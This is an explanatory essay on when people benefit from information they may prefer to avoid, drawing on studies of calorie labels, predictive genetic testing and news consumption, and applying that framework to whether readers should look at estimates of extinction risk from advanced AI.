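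Capitán, Thunström and colleagues did reduce avoidance in a large laboratory experiment on calorie information. Strengthening people's belief in their own ability to act made them less likely to avoid the calorie count, but so did stressing the long-term health risks of overeating. A diner can also use a calorie count immediately by ordering something else, whereas protecting oneself against polluted air takes continuing effort.

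### Who pays for the calorie label

Thunström (2019), in *Welfare effects of nudges*, tested the complaint about ruined popcorn. She asked 417 Americans to imagine eating out with a friend and choosing between creamy shrimp pasta and meatballs with pasta. They knew that one dish had 500 calories and the other 1,000, but not which. Thunström assigned the 1,000 calories to whichever dish each person preferred.

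About 21 percent of respondents thought calorie information would make them feel bad, 42 percent thought it would make them feel good, and 37 percent were neutral. People with little self-control over their eating were more likely to feel bad, but the correlation was weak (0.12).

People with low self-control also benefited less from calorie information. Thunström measured how much extra people would pay for their favorite of two dishes, with and without that information. Among those with high self-control, the amount fell from $6.70 to $4.43 when they knew the calories. Among those with low self-control, it was $5.15 without the information and $5.34 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people a label is supposed to help were therefore more likely to feel worse and less likely to change what they wanted to eat.

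Thunström also measured how much people would pay for calorie information. The average was 39 cents, but 22 percent of people would have paid at least 30 cents to avoid it. Most of those who put a negative value on it said they didn't want to think about calories when they ate out. Among the 388 people who answered consistently, the gains exceeded the losses by about $153. If everyone who disliked the information could have avoided it, the total gain would have been about $356. The difference of about $200 is a reason to give calorie counts to diners who ask, at least if asking is easy, instead of printing them where everyone has to see them.

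Participants in this experiment didn't eat anything and only predicted how they would feel. *Facing it* points out that self-reported feelings and willingness to pay are vulnerable to many reporting biases. Thunström herself notes that people with low self-control may also undervalue a label because of the weakness it is meant to correct. But research on actual posting laws suggests that labels do make people feel worse. *Chain Restaurant Calorie Posting Laws, Obesity, and Consumer Welfare* combines data on body weight and well-being with surveys, and the results fit a model in which labels both inform people and make them feel guilty about unhealthy food.

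### How long distress lasts after a predictive test

Genetic tests are a better way to check for hedonic forecasting errors, because researchers can follow people for months or years after the result. In *Interest in genetic susceptibility testing and disclosure of AD dementia risk*, healthy adults who imagined receiving an APOE result expected some worry and sadness even if the result was good, and more if it was bad. Earlier studies of people who actually received such results found no significant short-term depression or anxiety among carriers of ε4, the variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. This suggests that people overestimate the distress, though the two groups consisted of different people, and some of those who imagined a result may have misunderstood the scenario.

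Some people suffer even when average distress is low. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers* includes results for 76 people who learned their APOE status. Of the 27 with an ε4 variant, 8 felt depressed after one month, 5 after four months and 4 after ten months. None of those without the variant felt depressed at any point. Most felt relieved, and 34 of the 47 who answered after ten months still did.

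A Huntington's test is a harder case, because carriers of the gene are almost certain to develop the disease and there is no cure. Researchers who followed 29 carriers and 44 noncarriers found that carriers became more hopeless in the week after the result, while noncarriers became less so. Six months later, carriers were more likely to be avoiding thoughts of the disease. After three years, the two groups no longer differed significantly in how much their distress had changed since before the test. The effect of the good news had faded along with that of the bad. Many noncarriers still had relatives with the disease, and some may have felt guilty about being spared.

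If both reactions fade, the hedonic value of a test moves toward zero over time, whether it was positive or negative in the first week. But the decline isn't always steady. *Do Attachment Style and Emotion Regulation Strategies Indicate Distress in Predictive Testing?* covers Huntington's and two other inherited brain diseases. Its 33 carriers and 65 noncarriers had similarly low distress before the test and at the first follow-up. At the second follow-up, carriers were significantly more distressed, mainly because their distress had risen again to about its level before the test, while noncarriers' distress had stayed low. The three-year Huntington's study also lost about a quarter of its participants, so its three-year averages leave out some carriers who coped well at first but later developed symptoms and became severely depressed or suicidal.

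Women who learn that they carry a harmful BRCA variant, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, can have more frequent screening or preventive surgery. According to *Assessing Psychological Morbidity in Cancer-Unaffected BRCA1/2 Pathogenic Variant Carriers*, their anxiety peaks after the result and usually falls to the level of noncarriers, but women who were very anxious before the test may remain clinically anxious for much longer. In some studies, carriers were less anxious than women who had not taken the test.

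Comparing people who take a test with people who decline it doesn't measure hedonic value directly, because testing tends to attract people who think they can cope. In *Genetic Testing in Prion Disease*, a study of families at risk of rare and fatal brain diseases, about 65 percent of those who came for at least one consultation went on to take the test. Those who declined were very anxious, and so were both carriers and noncarriers. Because the researchers measured anxiety only once, they couldn't determine whether not knowing had made the untested people anxious or anxiety had led them to decline.

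The Alzheimer's studies covered an even narrower group. Many of them excluded people with clinically significant anxiety or depression and followed the rest for only about a year, as *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* notes. Volunteers usually also received education and psychological screening before the result, and *Dementia risk communication* cautions against assuming that other people would react as these highly motivated volunteers did. *Emotional distress following amyloid PET result disclosure* (Kim, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied 75 people who learned the results of brain scans for amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's, and found more distress in those who already had cognitive symptoms. The follow-up studies therefore support offering tests, with counseling, to people who want them much more than sending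 everyone their results.

Test results can also affect more than mood. Some people who learned their APOE status came to think less of their memory and did worse on memory tests, a harm that a depression questionnaire would not detect. But ε4 carriers in the United States were also more likely than noncarriers to plan to buy long-term care insurance. This is some evidence that an untreatable diagnosis can have instrumental value, because the carriers found a use for a result that no doctor could act on.

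A test result also affects people other than the person tested. In the three-year Huntington's study, the partners of carriers became more hopeless over time, while the partners of noncarriers became less so. The difference between the two groups of partners was still clear at the end of the study, when the carriers themselves no longer differed significantly from the noncarriers.

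## Deciding whether to look at distressing forecasts, including AI-risk estimates

An AI-risk estimate is a stated probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Unlike a genetic test result, which concerns one family and does not change, it concerns everyone and may change within a month. Sunstein did not write *Too Much Information* about such forecasts. The closest question in his online survey was whether people wanted to know how much warmer the planet will be in 2100, and most did not. Applying his framework to AI risk therefore extends it, but readers can still ask what an estimate would help them decide and how they would feel after seeing it.

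### The estimates in late 2026

Many people first saw AI-risk estimates in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that his post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported him and put the probability of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent.

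Other estimates refer to different events and dates. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports the answers of 1,321 of them. The expert panel in Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* considered a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks and counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic.

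| Who | Event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | Human extinction | No date | 10–20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Forecasting Research's experts, 2026 (median) | More than a tenth of humanity killed | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
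| Experts in *Prioritization of Risks*, late 2025 | A million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

The medians don't show most of the disagreement. In 2023, the middle 90 percent of the researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman considers predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he argues that AI systems can improve parts of themselves under human direction, but that nobody has shown the self-sustaining improvement on which the extinction scenario depends.

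Someone who asks a chatbot will see much less disagreement. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and the middle 90 percent answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, with a median of 10. Nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models probably repeat an average of what people have written. If so, asking five chatbots gives fewer independent opinions than asking five experts.

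### When an estimate would change a choice

Suppose a woman of forty is saving for retirement. Each year she gives up 70 units of enjoyment to gain 100 later, provided no catastrophe comes first. If p is her probability of a catastrophe, she gains on average as long as 100 × (1 − p) is more than 70, so she would save less only if p rose above 30 percent. She currently thinks p is about 10 percent, and every estimate she might find is between 5 and 20 percent, so she will save the same amount whichever one she reads. The estimate therefore has no value for this choice, just as a perfect medical test has none when the precaution doesn't work.

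Whether looking helps her depends on what she believed beforehand. If a frightening video had convinced her that the risk was 40 percent, she would have stopped saving. Reading several estimates might lower her own to 15 percent, and saving would then gain her 100 × 0.85 − 70 = 15 units on average. People who already fear the worst may have the most practical use for the estimates, although they probably also want to look the least.

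An estimate can also be useless for a choice because even a very low risk would be enough to justify acting. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, gave up mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he feared that AI could kill everyone. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, sets out the reasoning that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, that would save over eight million lives in expectation. A mathematician persuaded by this would change careers whether the total risk was 5 percent or 20 percent. They most need to find out whether mathematicians can lower the risk by that much, and an overall estimate doesn't help with that.

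An estimate matters to people who would act differently depending on what it turned out to be. Suppose a voter would support a pause in AI development if she thought the risk was above 10 percent, and she currently puts it at 8. She then reads an expert's estimate of 20. If experts usually agreed with each other and had been right before, she might give this estimate as much weight as her own view and move to 14 percent, which would change her vote. But experts disagree widely, so she might give it only a tenth of the total weight, move to 9.2 percent, and vote as before. Disagreement makes any single estimate less useful, though it can make learning why the experts disagree more useful.

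In Forecasting Research's figures, the median expert thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if AI could match or surpass the best humans by 2030 as if it were still just a capable assistant then. A voter with a threshold between 2 and 10 percent might therefore learn more from finding out how fast AI is advancing than from reading another overall estimate.

### Sunstein on uncertainty without probabilities

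The voter's calculation works only if she can judge how reliable the forecasters are, which may be impossible when nothing like the event has happened before. The economics writer Tim Harford complains about this in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), titled after a popular name for AI-risk estimates. He suggests that people who find the question too complicated "make up a number". Axios notes that inside an AI lab, "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

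*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) considers situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, and Sunstein thinks AI may be an example. He quotes Jon Elster, who says a political scientist could probably be persuaded to estimate the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on the estimate.

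In such a case, nobody can calculate the classical value of information, because the formula weights each possible piece of news by its probability. Sunstein has a partial solution for what he calls bounded uncertainty, where the probability or the payoff lies in a known range. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, an agency should go ahead without working out where in that range they fall. The woman saving for retirement can use the same break-even analysis. If the risk is between 5 and 20 percent, she should keep saving, wherever in that range it falls.

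Break-even analysis can't help the voter, because her threshold of 10 percent is inside the range. One old rule is to treat every probability in the range as equally likely, but Sunstein considers that arbitrary. Another, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks this can make sense when the worst outcome is intolerable and there is little to gain by risking it. But he doesn't recommend maximin in general, because precautions against AI might create risks of their own or prevent enormous benefits. A voter who followed it would need to know only that the threat was realistic, since the choice wouldn't depend on how likely the threat was. Sunstein doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and he calls the end of his essay a "(mildly desperate) request for help".

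The real range of estimates is also wider than the one in the retirement example. Some of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave answers above 30 percent, so a real saver could find an estimate on the other side of her threshold. That estimate would have some value to her, but probably not much, because she would also find many experts who put the risk near zero.

### One look or a daily habit

Reading one estimate has a different hedonic value from following the news about AI risk every day. Suppose an estimate makes a reader 3 units more worried, and the worry halves each week. The total over time is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ..., or 6 units. If the reader sees an equally upsetting story every week, the worry builds to about 6 units each week, or more than 300 over a year. The later stories are also less useful, since most repeat what the reader already knows.

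The follow-up studies of predictive testing give some reason to expect that worry about a single estimate would fade. But the patients in those studies had a final result to get used to, whereas a person who follows AI news sees a new estimate before the worry about the last one has faded.

Four studies with 1,145 people, reported in Kelly and Sharot's *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (2024), give better evidence about the daily habit. In the first two, participants browsed the web and submitted their histories, and the researchers used a word list to score how negative each page was. People who read more negative pages had slightly worse mental health, with correlations of about 0.13. People who were already in a worse mood chose more negative pages, and those who read such pages tended to be in a worse mood afterwards.

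In the third study, Kelly and Sharot tested cause and effect by randomly assigning 102 people to read either two very negative pages or two neutral ones. The negative pages lowered participants' mood. When everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, those who had read the negative pages chose pages that scored about 30 percent higher for negativity. This could become a loop in which low mood and negative reading reinforce each other, though the study followed only one cycle.

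In the fourth study, 109 people chose among real search results, and about half of them saw a label showing whether each page usually made readers feel better or worse. The labels led people to pick fewer negative pages. MIT News' *Study* reports that they also picked more positive ones, but that increase narrowly missed statistical significance in the main analysis. In a follow-up with 200 people, moods were better after more positive pages. Everyone in the follow-up saw labels, so it can't show how much the labels improved mood.

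Kelly and Sharot built a browser tool that scores web pages on feeling, usefulness for taking action, and how much they add to a reader's knowledge. The last two are close to instrumental and cognitive value. They don't recommend labeling pages by feeling alone, because a smoker who avoids upsetting pages about cancer might miss information that could save their life. Many stories about extinction would probably score poorly on feeling and action, but a first explanation of the subject might score well on knowledge.

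*Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (Kelly, Chi and colleagues, 2026) provides longer-term evidence. The researchers captured the phone screens of 145 adults every five seconds of use for up to a year. When people's screens were more negative than usual for them, they tended to report more depressive symptoms in their next fortnightly survey. People who generally saw more negative content than others were not more depressed. The effect was small on average and varied greatly from person to person. It was strongest for content that was gloomy without being exciting, so it may not apply to an alarming headline about extinction. The software rated the screens as images, so it may not have distinguished an article predicting the end of humanity from any other page of text.

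None of these studies was about AI risk, and no published study appears to have asked people whether they want to know AI-risk estimates or measured their distress after reading one. The air-pollution experiment in India could serve as a model, because its researchers sometimes overrode people's choices at random. The same design could separate the effect of reading an estimate from existing differences between people who seek one out and people who don't.

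### Do people turn away from talk of extinction?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction are a poor way to get the public to demand AI regulation. They rely partly on terror management theory, which describes how people defend themselves against the thought of death. On this view, a message like "everyone dies" may catch people's attention, but most will then minimize or reject it. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, those about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people.

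That result doesn't establish why the message did badly. People may have avoided thinking about death, or they may have found extinction by AI unlikely. Trippenbach and colleagues report that much of the public does find it unlikely, and they point out that the danger is abstract and unlike anything most people have experienced. The difference matters for hedonic value because a person who dismisses a warning as science fiction isn't protecting themselves from dread.

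A survey at Harvard seems to suggest the opposite. In March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the risk, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

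The survey is decent evidence that some people will listen to the argument and accept it, which suggests that talk of extinction doesn't make everyone defensive. But the newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and people who avoid thoughts of death had probably stayed at home. Even before the talk, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Some may also have given higher answers afterwards because they felt that was expected, and Soares had an interest in the result as both the speaker and a co-author of the survey paper. The survey measured beliefs and confidence, so it can't show whether the talk distressed anyone.

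The reaction to Coxon's post fits less well with the idea that the public won't engage. Later that month, Common Dreams reported a poll in which more than two-thirds of US voters supported a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until guardrails were in place and to ban superintelligence. But a burst of attention followed by dismissal would be consistent with terror management theory, and polls taken within weeks of the post can't rule out that pattern.

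### When one person's ignorance affects others

Public pressure depends on many people knowing about a risk, but each of them has little selfish reason to find out. Suppose ten million people learned about the risk from AI and pressed their governments so effectively that the risk fell by one percentage point. Each person's share of that reduction would be one in a billion, a gain in their own safety so small that even mild distress would outweigh it. But across eight billion people, each share would save eight lives in expectation. A reader's willingness to pay for the estimate would leave out most of this benefit unless the reader cared a great deal about strangers.

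*Heads in the Sand* (Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo, 2025) examines whether ignorance of this kind can spread. Its model builds on work by Roland Bénabou. In it, the members of a group may face a bad outcome, and each member who stays ignorant makes it worse for everyone. A member who looks can reduce the harm but has to live with the news until the outcome occurs.

An example shows how one person's avoidance can lead to another's. Suppose a bad event has a probability of one half, and dread grows with the square of the expected loss, so an expected loss of L feels like −L²/100. If everyone else in the group looks, a member will lose 20 in the bad event if she looks too and 30 if she doesn't. Looking gives her an even chance of feeling −4 or 0, which averages −2. If she stays ignorant, she expects to lose 15 and feels −2.25, so she looks.

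If everyone else avoids the news, she will lose 40 from the event if she looks and 50 if she doesn't. Looking now gives her an even chance of feeling −16 or 0, an average of −8, while ignorance feels like −6.25. So she avoids the news too, although looking would reduce her loss by 10. The whole group can end up ignorant for this reason. People with a different pattern of feelings look when others don't, because others' ignorance has made the outlook so bleak that not knowing already feels terrible, and looking can't make them feel much worse.

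Sonderegger and colleagues tested this with 465 people at the University of Nottingham, in groups of about 27. At the end of the session, a group might have to listen to unpleasant screams through headphones, and each person could either find out right away whether this would happen or wait. Each person who chose to find out lowered the volume slightly for the whole group. The researchers told some groups that 80 percent of people in an earlier session had avoided the news, and others that 20 percent had.

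Avoidance was 33 percent in the first condition and 24 percent in the second. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), but it grew when the researchers controlled for personal characteristics. People who thought many others were avoiding the news also expected to feel worse if they learned that the screams were coming, but they did not expect to feel any different about good news. These results fit the model better than they fit simple conformity.

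People differed widely around the average. When participants said what they would do at each possible level of avoidance by others, about 42 percent always chose to find out and just under 9 percent never did. Of the around 40 percent who responded to what others did, half became more likely to avoid the news as avoidance spread and half became less likely. In simulated groups otherwise made up of people who became more likely to avoid it, adding 10 percent who never look raised the typical share of avoiders from 0 to 22 percent. With 20 percent who never look, typically everyone avoided the news.

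The experiment threatened people with a few minutes of screaming, which is far milder than human extinction, and each person in a group of 27 had a noticeable effect on the volume. In a country of millions, the personal benefit of looking nearly disappears, which should make avoidance more tempting. The experiment also suggests that public attention could help, because people may find it less frightening to look if they think many others are taking the risk seriously.

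The analogy fails because finding out lowered the volume automatically in the experiment, whereas reading an AI-risk estimate can reduce the risk only if the reader then votes, donates, changes jobs or persuades someone else. A fourteen-year-old who sees Hubinger's post at bedtime can do few of these things, and frightening many people doesn't make them safer if none of them act.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) endorses the software engineer Bryan Cantrill's view that it is irresponsible for technologists to spread this kind of fear. Gold adds that the public hears "10 percent" as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. If so, the estimates distress people without informing them well.

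This objection is weaker for adults who can vote. A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and politicians can respond to opinions like that even when each voter has almost no influence. But people can form such an opinion once they know that many informed people take the danger seriously. They don't need to check whether the latest estimate is 8 percent or 12, and checking every day would add to their distress without increasing their influence.
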